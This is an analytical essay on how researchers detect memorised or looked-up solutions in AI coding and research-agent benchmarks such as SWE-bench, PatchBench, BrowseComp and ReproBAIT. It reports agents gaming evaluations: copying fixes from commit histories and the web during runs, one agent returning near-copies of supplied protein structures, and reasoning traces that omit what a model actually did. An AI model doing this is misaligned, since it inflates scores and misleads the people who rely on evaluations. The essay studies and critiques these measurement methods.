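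Three models were each tested in two settings. In the first, the model worked alone and saw the code that the developers had changed, such as the surrounding function, but could not explore the rest of the program or run anything. In the second, the same model worked as an agent with the whole program, the crashing input and the tools to test its patch.

| Model and agent | Similar patches, model alone | Similar patches, agent |
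|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

### Memory or the obvious fix

Shen and colleagues suggest that agents see more of the surrounding code, which helps the model retrieve the patch it memorised. This is plausible, since a longer excerpt from a document often helps a model continue it. But an agent that sees more code and can test its work is also more likely to find the right fix by itself. If a flaw has one natural fix, better engineering produces more patches like the developers'. Either explanation would account for the rise from 11% to 25%.

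Agents could also easily arrive at fixes similar to the published ones independently. Many of these flaws come from reading or writing past the end of a block of memory, and the standard fix is to check the length first. The crash report helps locate the code to change. In 208 of the 300 tasks, the developers had changed a function that appears in the report, and 81% of Codex's patches did the same. Two engineers who add a length check to the same function will often write nearly the same lines.

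An example patch from Shen and colleagues, for a flaw in the image-file library OpenEXR, shows how hard it is to tell recall from new work. Codex added the same check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value, but it wrote a different error message, added a comment and changed the limit of a loop. The different wording counts a little against verbatim recall. Codex may still have recalled the idea for the check, but an engineer who read the crash report could also have written the same one.

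Matching error messages would be much better evidence, because independent programmers rarely choose the same words. DiffBLEU sensibly masks these messages so that rewording one doesn't hide a copied fix. A follow-up could run DiffBLEU and then count how many of the patches it finds similar also share an unusual message or an arbitrary number with the original.

The amount of recall implied by the 25% depends on how often independent patches score above 0.75. If every recalled patch scores above 0.75 and 2% of independent patches do too, about 23% of the agents' patches were recalled. That share falls to 17% if the rate for independent patches is 10%, and to 6% if it is 20%. Shen and colleagues did not measure the rate for independent patches, so their result is compatible with a great deal of recall or very little.

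### Moving the flaws to new code

Shen and colleagues then built PatchBench, a benchmark of 213 new tasks, to make memorised patches less useful. They moved each old flaw into the newest version of its program that could still contain it. They then altered the surrounding code, for example by renaming variables and reordering blocks, so that the original patch would no longer work. They also wrote a new reference patch for each task.

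On these tasks, the share of similar patches fell to 0% for Codex, 1.4% for Claude Code and 0.9% for OpenHands. The drop does not by itself show that the earlier similarity came from memory, because Shen and colleagues had also changed which flaws they used. They kept only those that the developers had fixed outside the functions in the crash report, because they wanted agents to search for the underlying cause. This removed the tasks on which agents and developers were most likely to write similar patches.

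About 40% of the new patches scored zero, which Shen and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agents had edited none of the places the reference patch changed. An agent with no memory of the old fixes would show the same drop if it tended to add its check at the point of the crash. Moving and altering a sample of the original SEC-bench tasks while keeping the same flaws would isolate the effect of the new code.

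The pass rates are some evidence against a large role for recall. Codex removed the original crash in 97.3% of the old tasks and 97.2% of the new ones. If it had relied on memorised patches for the old tasks, its success rate should have dropped on the new ones, where those patches don't work. But the comparison is weak because the two sets contain different flaws and the test is very easy to pass. An agent can often stop one crash with a local check that leaves the underlying fault in place.

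For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues added a stricter test, which tries related crashing inputs and checks that the program still behaves correctly on ordinary ones. Codex passed this test on only 59.2% of the new tasks. Shen and colleagues did not report how it did on the old tasks under this test. That comparison would be more informative, because a pass rate of 59% leaves room for recall to raise the score on the old tasks.

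### Tasks that determine how much code overlaps

How much independent solutions overlap depends heavily on the kind of task. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' successful solutions with the gold patch, the human-written code change that a coding benchmark uses as its reference solution. In the refactoring tasks, agents reorganise existing code without changing what it does, and in the test-writing tasks, they write new tests for a program. Overlap is measured by the Jaccard similarity of the added lines, which is the number of lines the two solutions share divided by the number of distinct lines in both combined.

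| Task | Average similarity to the gold patch |
|---|---|
| Refactoring, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |
| Refactoring, GPT-5.4 | 0.35 |
| Test writing, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 | 0.08–0.11 |

Raghavendra and colleagues reasoned that a model repeating gold patches would produce a cluster of Jaccard similarity scores near 1. They saw no such cluster, so they concluded that the agents had generated their code independently. They describe the refactoring solutions as sharing a third to a half of their added lines with the gold patch, but Jaccard similarity understates the overlap. If two patches are the same length, a score of 0.51 means they share about 68% of their lines, and a score of 0.35 means about 52%.

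Without independent solutions to the same refactoring tasks, a score of 0.51 is not evidence for or against recall. Refactoring often consists of moving existing code, and two people who move the same function to the same new file add the same lines. Many of the tasks also specify the interface that the new code must provide. New tests leave much more freedom, which probably explains most of the fall to about 0.1.

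Stricter matching can reduce false alarms. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) argues that approximate matching suits ordinary text better than code, where the same short sequences recur because the language requires them. It counts only exact copies of code from the training data and excludes very short ones such as `a = 1`. But exact matching misses any copy the model has altered.

*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, looks for exact matches across entire applications. Its agents receive a running application and must build a working imitation. On Ubuntu, macOS, Windows and Android, they cannot see the original source code. To check for recall, the researchers removed comments and common boilerplate, counted identical lines, and divided by the number of lines in the original. The median overlap was between 0.014% and 0.088%, depending on the platform, and the highest for any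 application was 3.2%.

These figures look smaller because they are percentages of the original's code, not the imitation's. The median imitation contains 16.9% as much code as the original, so it would score about 17% even if every line were copied. For an imitation of that size, an overlap of 3.2% would mean that 19% of its own lines came from the original. The researchers inspected the highest-scoring cases and found scattered short fragments, not large copied sections.

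On Ubuntu and macOS, agents also switched to the platform's native toolkit in 75% of their imitations of applications built with web-based toolkits. The code for a button then looks different even if the agent remembers the original design perfectly. This check is convincing evidence against wholesale copying of source code, but *RECREATIONWORLD* notes that the check cannot detect recalled code that the agent has renamed or reorganised.

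### What a sound null baseline needs

A sound null baseline uses solutions to the same task by people or models that cannot have drawn on the published solution. Solutions to other tasks are a poor substitute because they lack features the task itself requires, such as particular libraries and data files.

Kaggle competitors share public notebooks during a competition, so it is difficult to guarantee that two solutions were written independently. Winning solutions are a better source of independent code than popular notebooks, because winning teams usually publish after the deadline and are unlikely to have copied each other's final code. Both teams may have borrowed from the same public notebook, but researchers can remove any code that was public before the deadline and compare the rest.

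The baseline should also match the agent's solutions in quality. Working solutions to a problem tend to resemble each other more than failed attempts do, because there are more ways to be wrong. If researchers compare an agent's successful patches with a baseline that includes failed ones, the agent's patches will look recalled simply because they work.

Human solutions are also an imperfect baseline because models tend to write code in similar ways, as Sağlam and Schmid found with GPT-4, and their style may be closer to some published solutions than to others. Solutions from a model whose training data predates the published solution would match the agent's style better. But such a model is usually older and weaker, so its solutions may fail more often and make the baseline too low. Using both baselines would show whether the result depends on which one is chosen.

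When two current models use the same technique, that does not show that each found it independently. Brilliantov and colleagues describe two runs of Malena, one on GLM 5.2 and one on Kimi K3, in a competition about diagnosing eye disease. Both runs used an uncommon technique, taking their own predictions on unlabelled images as extra training data. No run with the other systems in that comparison did this. Brilliantov and colleagues call it independent rediscovery, but they also describe the technique as borrowed from the Kaggle community. Both models may have learned it from the same forum posts.

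Comparing models' code can still help identify recall. In *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), 13 models built the same 186 software projects from written specifications, without network access. Each project has an original on GitHub. If one model's code overlapped with the originals far more than the others' did, the shared specifications alone could not explain the difference. Recall would then be a leading explanation, along with differences in skill and coding style. But if all the models remembered the originals equally well, the comparison would not detect it.

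Chan and colleagues took the highest score among 50 notebooks. If an independent script has a 0.5% chance of exceeding a threshold with any one notebook, and the comparisons are independent, it has a 22% chance of exceeding the threshold with at least one of the 50. Researchers also need to compare each independent script in the baseline with the same number of notebooks and keep its highest score.

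A baseline of this kind would be affordable for security patches. Three engineers who had never seen the official fixes could each patch the same 100 flaws, using the same crash reports and tools that the agents received. Their 300 patches would be enough to estimate, to within a few percentage points, how often independent work scores above 0.75 on DiffBLEU. If the engineers' rate was close to 25%, memory would not be needed to explain why the agents' patches resemble the developers'. Recall would be the most likely explanation for most of the similar patches if the rate was 2%.

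## Signs of memory in what agents and models write

An agent working from memory may write something it could not have read in the task or worked out from the data, such as the wording of another programmer's comment. Researchers search the traces of ordinary runs for details like this. Some also question the model directly to see whether it can recite the solution.

### Rebuilding biology tools offline

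Some developers of biological design tools publish a paper but keep the code private, to protect their business or to prevent misuse. Withholding the code gives little protection if an agent can rebuild the tool from the paper. The UK's AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether agents could do so for three tools. Two of the tools have public code, so *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether the agents were working from memory.

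ProteinMPNN, released in 2022, proposes an amino acid sequence that should fold into a given protein shape. RFdiffusion3, from September 2025, generates new protein structures. The third tool, which Muthupandiyan and colleagues do not name, designs drug-like molecules. Its developers described it in a paper but never released the code.

They built agents on four models and gave each one the training data, 12 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, and either the abstract of the tool's paper or the full text. The agents could install software packages but had no other internet access. They ran each combination three times, for 72 runs in total. The score is the rebuilt tool's result on one measure, as a percentage of the original tool's result. For ProteinMPNN, that measure is how often the proposed amino acids match those of the natural protein.

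Muthupandiyan and colleagues used two tests for memory. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, searched each trace for details of the original implementation that were not in the supplied material. It labelled a run "clear" if the agent had accurately reproduced several non-obvious details, and "suggestive" if the signs were inconclusive. The researchers told it to ignore the tool's name, standard design choices and anything in the supplied paper or data. The second test measured how much of the agent's code matched the original exactly in stretches of at least 25 tokens.

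The judge flagged 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN runs, counting both labels:

| Model | Material supplied | Average score | Runs flagged, of 3 | Average code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Abstract | 101.0% | 3 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Full paper | 109.5% | 2 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Abstract | 82.1% | 0 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full paper | 90.5% | 2 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Abstract | 87.1% | 2 | 0.1% |
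| Kimi K3 | Full paper | 92.0% | 3 | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Abstract | 67.9% | 2 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Full paper | 76.7% | 3 | 0.2% |

It flagged 4 of 24 runs for RFdiffusion3, where the average overlap never exceeded 0.3%, and 3 of 24 for the closed-source tool, which had no public code to compare. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that there is moderate evidence of memorisation for ProteinMPNN, the oldest and most widely copied of the three, and little for the other two.

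### Where the two tests disagree

The runs by Claude Opus 5 with the abstract and Kimi K3 with the paper had the most copied code. For each model, this was also the only group in which the judge flagged every run. The test results differ most for Qwen. The judge flagged five of its six ProteinMPNN runs, but its code had almost nothing in common with the original.

Strategy recall would produce this pattern, because the judge can detect it but the exact-match test can't. A judge that flags too readily would also produce this pattern.

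An average overlap of 6.3% is hard to judge because Muthupandiyan and colleagues did not measure how much independently written versions of ProteinMPNN overlap. As a rough check, two other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen, did the same task with an average overlap of 0.2% or less, so the task itself doesn't force long exact matches. One run may also have overlapped much more than the average, since one run with 19% overlap and two with none would give the same figure.

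The scores don't closely follow the signs of memory. With only the abstract, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 82% of the original tool's result with no flags and no measurable overlap. Qwen reached 68% with two of three runs flagged. Claude Opus 5 scored higher but copied less with the full paper than with the abstract. An agent can evidently achieve most of the original tool's result without reproducing its code, though GPT-5.6 Sol may have remembered the design in a way neither test could detect. It remains unknown how much of Claude Opus 5's 101% depended on memory.

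### False alarms on a tool with no public code

The closed-source tool has no public code for a model to memorise, so the three flags there need another explanation. The models may have trained on the tool's paper or on discussions of it, but the agent had the full paper available in all three flagged runs, so remembering it would have added nothing. The judge probably mistook something the agent had read, or had chosen on its own, for something it remembered.

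If all three were false alarms, the judge's false-alarm rate on this tool was 12.5%. At that rate, the judge would falsely flag three ProteinMPNN runs, far fewer than the 17 it flagged. It would also falsely flag three RFdiffusion3 runs, so the four flags there are very weak evidence.

All seven flags on RFdiffusion3 and the closed-source tool were for Qwen, and all were only "suggestive". The judge flagged half of Qwen's runs on the closed-source tool, which has no public code, so the five flags on Qwen's ProteinMPNN runs are much less convincing. For the other three models, the judge flagged 12 of 18 ProteinMPNN runs and none of the 36 runs on the other tools. This is good evidence that the judge was detecting something specific to ProteinMPNN, though the closed-source tool is an imperfect control because it is simpler and has fewer unusual details for an agent to reproduce.

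The judge also flagged slightly more runs when the agent had the full paper (14 of 36) than when it had the abstract (10 of 36). If anything, a detector of memory should flag fewer runs with the full paper, because details the agent could have read there aren't evidence of memory. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it would also be expected if the judge sometimes mistook details from the supplied paper for recalled ones.

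*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, also reports this weakness in model judges. It compared three judges with human labels on 200 samples. The judges agreed well with people on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read. They did worse at deciding whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. A model judging whether an agent recalled a detail also needs the whole log, because it has to rule out every file and tool output that could have supplied that detail. An ordinary text search of the supplied files and the earlier trace would catch some of the judge's mistakes with little extra work.

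### Copying known structures from the supplied data

On RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol built a lookup table of known protein structures instead of training a model to generate new ones. It scored between 89.5% and 105.3% in its six runs, while no other agent exceeded 60%. Between 86% and 98% of the structures it returned were near-identical to entries in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive from which the task had supplied 51,000 structures as training data.

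Neither memory test flagged any of these runs, correctly, because the agent copied from files it had been given. An agent can therefore pass a test for recall without having done the task. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found the copying by comparing the tool's outputs with the archive. The runs were also suspiciously cheap, averaging under $5, compared with $54 for Claude Opus 5.

### Requirements that the task never states

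Some tests pass only if the code has a feature that the task description never mentions. This flaw can help reveal recall, because an agent that hasn't seen the published solution has to guess the feature.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, contains many such tests. Each of its 500 tasks gives the agent a bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project and the project's code before the change. To pass, the agent's code must pass hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details,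 so many correct solutions would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.

GPT-5.2 nonetheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, had tests that required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning contained the parameter's name and a guess that it was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django had introduced it in version 4.1.

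This is strong evidence that GPT-5.2 used knowledge from outside the task. That knowledge could have come from Django's release notes, which also describe the parameter, rather than from the gold patch, and an experienced Django developer might also remember it. Whatever its source, the knowledge makes the score overstate how well the model would repair software it had never seen.

A pass is stronger evidence of recall when the missing requirement is harder to guess. Suppose a test requires a function name that 60% of agents recalling the solution would use, but only 2% of those working independently. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 30. If 20% of independent agents would choose the name, the ratio is only 3. One of OpenAI's examples, from the code checker Pylint, requires a function named `get_annotation`. The tests import it alongside `get_visibility`, so a programmer who followed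 the same naming pattern might well choose that name. In another example, from the mathematics library SymPy, the description mentions one fault in a function while the tests cover three, but a thorough engineer could find the other two without having seen the fix.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. An agent working without recall that has a 2% chance of guessing the name has an 18% chance of guessing it at least once in ten tries. Researchers could estimate the guessing rate from repeated attempts by a model trained before the fix was published.

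### Comments and identifiers from the original fix

Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, used unstated requirements to detect copied solutions. His company, Endor Labs, sells software security tools and runs a benchmark of 200 tasks in which agents fix known vulnerabilities. In some tasks, the tests are so closely tied to the official fix that even a correct solution usually fails. Endor Labs leaves these tasks out of its adjusted scores but keeps them in the benchmark, because passing one suggests copying.

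Compagna attributed 33 of Claude Fable 5's 200 solutions to recall, only five of them on the overly strict tasks. Most of the evidence came from details in the patches. The agent cited the vulnerability's official identifier, CVE-2020-13757, in a patch for the encryption library python-rsa, though the identifier appeared in neither the task nor the code. It included changelog notes in a patch for the template library Jinja, naming the versions in which the developers had made their changes. A 34-line patch for the numerical library NumPy matched the developers' version character for character, including the comments.

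Details like these are better evidence than a pass on a strict test. An agent could guess a function's name, since there are only so many sensible ones, but it is very unlikely to guess a vulnerability's official identifier or the wording of a long comment. Such details are also easy to check, since anyone with the task files can search them for the identifier. The total of 33 is less certain, because Compagna gives no error rate for the software that selected suspicious solutions or for the language model that then inspected them.

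Endor Labs counted 28 cases of recall when it ran the same model in a different agent program, Cursor, which suggests that the number depends more on the model than on the software around it. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, the company confirmed only 17 cases of cheating, 16 of them recall. In 12 of the 17, Endor Labs found that the model had recalled the structure of the solution but written the fix differently. Those cases are close to strategy recall, and they are much harder than a copied comment to tell apart from a model arriving at the same solution independently.

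### Scores without the suspicious tasks

A developer can also use a model judge to estimate how much of a benchmark score would remain without recalled solutions. Anthropic did this in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The judge was a Claude model that compared every patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability of memorisation. It was instructed to discount similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program looked for copied comments.

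Anthropic removed a task for all the models compared if either check flagged any of their attempts at it. It repeated the comparison at every level of strictness. At its main setting, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

That is convincing for recall that leaves a visible mark on the patch. Varying the strictness addresses the objection that Anthropic chose a convenient cut-off, but it doesn't catch cases the judge misses altogether. If the judge gave a case of strategy recall a probability near zero, the task would remain in the comparison at almost every setting. Anthropic also noticed that as it restored the flagged tasks, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about level, and it acknowledges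 that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder ones.

### How far written reasoning reveals its sources

In one case Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview derived, built and tested its own solution, and only then seemed to recall the official patch. Its final code contained the official patch's exact helper functions. A comparison of the patches would count this as memorised, although the trace shows that a working solution came first. If the trace is accurate, memory changed the form of the answer but was not needed to find it. In the Django example, by contrast, GPT-5.2 mentioned `edit_only` before it wrote the code.

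This makes the trace valuable if the written reasoning is a fair account of how the model reached its answer, but the account is often incomplete. In recent safety tests, AI developers have found models whose written reasoning left out what they were really doing, some more often than others. Recall adds another difficulty, because a model has no record of where it learned something. It may produce the right idea and then a plausible derivation of it, without intending to conceal anything.

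A correct, specific reference to the published solution is strong evidence of recall, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. Suppose 10% of runs rely on recall, and agents mention the source in 30% of those runs and never in the others. A run with no mention then still has about a 7% chance of relying on recall.

The same caution applies to reasoning that looks independent. Claude Fable 5 was the first model to solve four of the tasks in Endor Labs' benchmark, and two of its patches closely resembled the official fixes. One of the two, for the encryption library jwcrypto, limited the size of compressed messages, as the official fix did. Compagna leaned towards counting both patches as new work, partly because the agent's reasoning derived the fixes step by step. For jwcrypto, the agent had modelled the limit on a similar one elsewhere in the code. A reader can check that the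 similar limit exists, so this reasoning is better evidence than a general explanation of why large messages are dangerous. It shows that the agent could have found the fix from the code, but a model that remembered the fix could have given the same justification.

An agent's experiments and their results are more reliable evidence than its explanations. If an agent tried three approaches, measured each and kept the best, the trace contains the commands and outputs regardless of what the agent wrote in its reasoning, but they don't show why it thought of those three.

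### Asking models to recite the answer

In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI also tested directly whether models had memorised the tasks. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could change its questions, rewrite the tested model's general instructions, or supply the opening words of the answer. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task the tested model had revealed. For the strongest cases, a further judge checked that GPT-5 had not itself revealed too much.

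All three models reproduced gold patches or exact details of the task descriptions for some tasks. OpenAI does not report how many tasks this affected, so the result shows that contamination exists but not how widespread it is. The published examples also vary in what they show.

In the most impressive example, Gemini was given only a task's identifier and recited the change to Django's username rules, including the line numbers. Skill alone could not produce that. But Gemini's version of the task description included the corrected rule. If that version is accurate, an agent reading the task would not have needed to remember the patch.

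Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment and several lines of code that the gold patch deleted from the astronomy library Astropy. Claude could have learned these lines from any copy of the library from before the fix, and an agent attempting the task would find them in the file. The quotation is clear evidence that the model memorised Astropy's code, but much weaker evidence that it memorised the solution.

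When given part of another Django task's description as a hint, GPT-5.2-Chat recited the two new lines of the gold patch correctly but put them in the wrong place. The gold patch first checks whether the username was supplied under another name, such as `email`, and then rejects the login if it is still missing. GPT-5.2-Chat's version puts the rejection first, so it would break logins that supply only an `email`.

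None of these recitations shows that an agent used the patch in a normal run. The interrogator had up to 15 turns, named the benchmark and asked for the text. An agent solving the task usually sees a bug report and a large body of code, without the identifier or a request to remember anything, and may not recall the same passage. OpenAI also interrogated versions of the models that don't reason at length, whereas GPT-5.2 solved the 31 nearly impossible tasks with its reasoning switched on.

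Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* makes a similar argument about tasks in which an agent watches a program run and has to rebuild it. It argues that a model may be able to continue a source file from its first lines and still be unable to retrieve the file from the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Vetto makes such tasks from public code, so it has an interest in saying this, but the distinction is sound. *LeakScale*'s results are consistent with it, since its models often got questions wrong after training on the answers.

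Mistakes in a recited patch could help show whether an agent relies on memory in ordinary runs. If an agent working on the Django login task put the two lines in the same wrong place as GPT-5.2-Chat did, that would be a sign that it was drawing on the same faulty memory. Comparing recited patches with those from ordinary runs would take little work, because both already exist.

### SWE-bench Pro, recommended and withdrawn

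OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks. The same questioning of models had found fewer and milder signs of contamination on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch from memory.

Later in 2026 the company withdrew that recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter had picked out 286 tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. As before, many had tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out what the tests required. Others had misleading descriptions,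 or tests so lenient that incomplete solutions passed.

These figures imply that the best model passed some tasks with faulty requirements. About 170 to 180 tasks were too strict, incompletely described or misleading, not counting those whose main fault was lenient testing. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. Even if the model passed all the remaining tasks, it must have passed roughly 26 to 36 of these faulty ones, and more if it failed any of the others. Some of those passes were probably good guesses, since an agent can often infer a missing requirement from the surrounding code. But their traces are the ones most worth searching for recalled details.

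Outsiders can do that search only if they know which requirements are missing. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish the hidden requirements its tests assume, its checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. However, later models may train on the published list of requirements, which would then no longer help catch them. Releasing the list together with traces from models that had already finished training would avoid most of that problem.

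A model can also satisfy an unstated requirement by copying a solution it finds rather than recalling one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories during the run.

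## Solutions looked up during a run

Unlike recall, looking up a solution during a run leaves a record in the trace. The agent must search, open a page or run a command, for example to find a fix in a commit history, and the trace includes both the request and the result. An auditor can read that record even if the agent never mentions the source in its written reasoning. Researchers can also block the source and run the task again, which they can't do with a model's memory.

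The audit depends on how complete the record of the run is. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that commercial research agents often return only a summary and a list of web addresses. An outsider can then check which pages the agent cited or visited, but not what it searched for or when it changed its answer.

### Benchmark answers on the web

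Search-time contamination occurs when an agent's search returns material derived from the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured it in three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions written by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They logged every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any web address pointed to a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.

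The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% of those in SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% of the attempts at GPQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, two agents were clearly more accurate on the contaminated questions, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the contaminated questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%.

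The effect on a whole benchmark is much smaller. If accuracy falls by 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions, the overall score falls by about half a point. A summary by NIST, the US standards agency, makes the problem sound far larger than it was because it omits that the 15% figure applies only to the contaminated questions.

The address check is crude, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. It misses copies on any other site, and for Humanity's Last Exam it flags any Hugging Face address containing the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete". Even a correct match shows only that the agent found a copy of the benchmark, which may not include the answers. Wang and colleagues separate three grades of leakage:

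| Grade | What the agent retrieves | How Wang and colleagues detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result pointing to a dataset or exam-question site | Matching web addresses |
| Question context | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | Longest stretch of text shared with the question, as a share of the question's length |
| Explicit answer | The question together with its correct answer | A language model judges the retrieved text |

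They checked the model judge against human labels. On one benchmark, it found 83.3% of the answer leaks with no false alarms, though it flagged only 10 cases. On another, 94.85% of its flags were correct.

Wang and colleagues ran an open research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six medical benchmarks. On four of them, the agent was more accurate on questions for which it saw a suspicious link, and on the other two it was less accurate. Seeing an explicit answer mattered more than seeing a link. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 95% of those right, compared with 84% when it had seen only a link.

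Their headline claim that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% is harder to accept. It comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and the judge found explicit answers for only three. Marking all three wrong would lower the score by 2 percentage points. The other half of the effect would have to come from leaks the judge missed, or from pages that helped without giving the answer.

An agent can also find an answer it didn't need. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Since it got only three questions wrong without search, at most about three of the 60 leaked answers could have corrected a wrong answer.

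### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

Some benchmarks test an agent's ability to look things up. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that an agent can answer only by searching the web persistently, so the trace of an honest run contains many retrieved pages. The agent bypasses the task only when it finds the benchmark's own answers or a discussion of them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first reported a score of 86.81%, in a setup where one agent delegates searches to several others. In March 2026 the company reviewed the runs with an improved detector and found that the agents had solved 11 questions (0.9%) in an unintended way. It blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions. The agents answered eight correctly, which lowered the score to 86.57%.

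Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 percentage points, whereas the new runs lowered it by 0.24. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because Anthropic repeated only questions that the agents had already got right. Agents that answer 87% of questions correctly would typically miss one or two of any 11 on a second try. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions according to what the agent had retrieved, whether or not its answer was right.

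In the best single-agent setup, the new detector found three unintended solutions that the old one missed. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. These corrections are small, so leaked answers that left a visible sign explain very little of Opus 4.6's result. They also show that an automated review can miss leaks that a better one finds a month later.

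### Fixes left in repository histories

Each SWE-bench task comes with a repository that stores the project's history, and some copies also included commits made after the bug was fixed. The benchmark's developers had written code to remove these later commits, but it missed some. In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified, including researchers at Meta, reported that agents were finding fixes in the commits that remained.

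Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the developers have since removed future history from the files and did more cleaning in early 2026. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer. Cursor downloaded its copies of the tasks before the fix, so its results show what agents do when the history is still there.

Cursor had a model read 731 traces of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without telling it which runs had passed. The auditing model found that the agent had taken the fix from the public web in 57% of the traces and from the repository's history in 9%. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

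Jain then repeated the tests in a sealed environment that replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked internet access except to sites that supply software packages.

| Model | Benchmark | Score with open access | Score when sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
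| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, sealing the environment so that agents can't look up solutions reverses the order of the bottom three models. A comparison can therefore rank models incorrectly even if every agent had the same access to solutions, because some agents look them up far more than others.

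Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55% of all tasks. Sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 percentage points, to 73%. If retrieved fixes account for the whole drop, the agent could solve about three-quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix without retrieving anything. Counting all of those runs as failures would have given a score of 32%, far below its score in the sealed environment.

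The 73% is also an imperfect measure of new work. An agent that can't download a fix may still remember it. Sealing also removes documentation that programmers normally consult, so some of the drop in score may come from losing legitimate help. Cursor doesn't report how often its auditor was wrong, but the sealed scores don't depend on the auditor. They are also more convincing because they include a poor result for Cursor's own model.

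Agents sometimes looked for a fix because they had worked out that one existed. In a task based on a 2019 bug in the data-processing program jq, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on its machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Jain doesn't count such cases, but he reports that attempts to find answers became more common when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

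### Defences and their gaps

Cutting off network access is the most reliable defence. The ReproBAIT tests, in which agents rebuild biology tools, came close to this by allowing only package installation. In software tasks, however, a package site may offer a later release of the program the agent is repairing, with the fix included. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests AI models, found agents cheating on coding benchmarks by looking up newer versions of the code. Files supplied with the task also need checking, which is why ReplicationBench masks the results in the papers given to agents.

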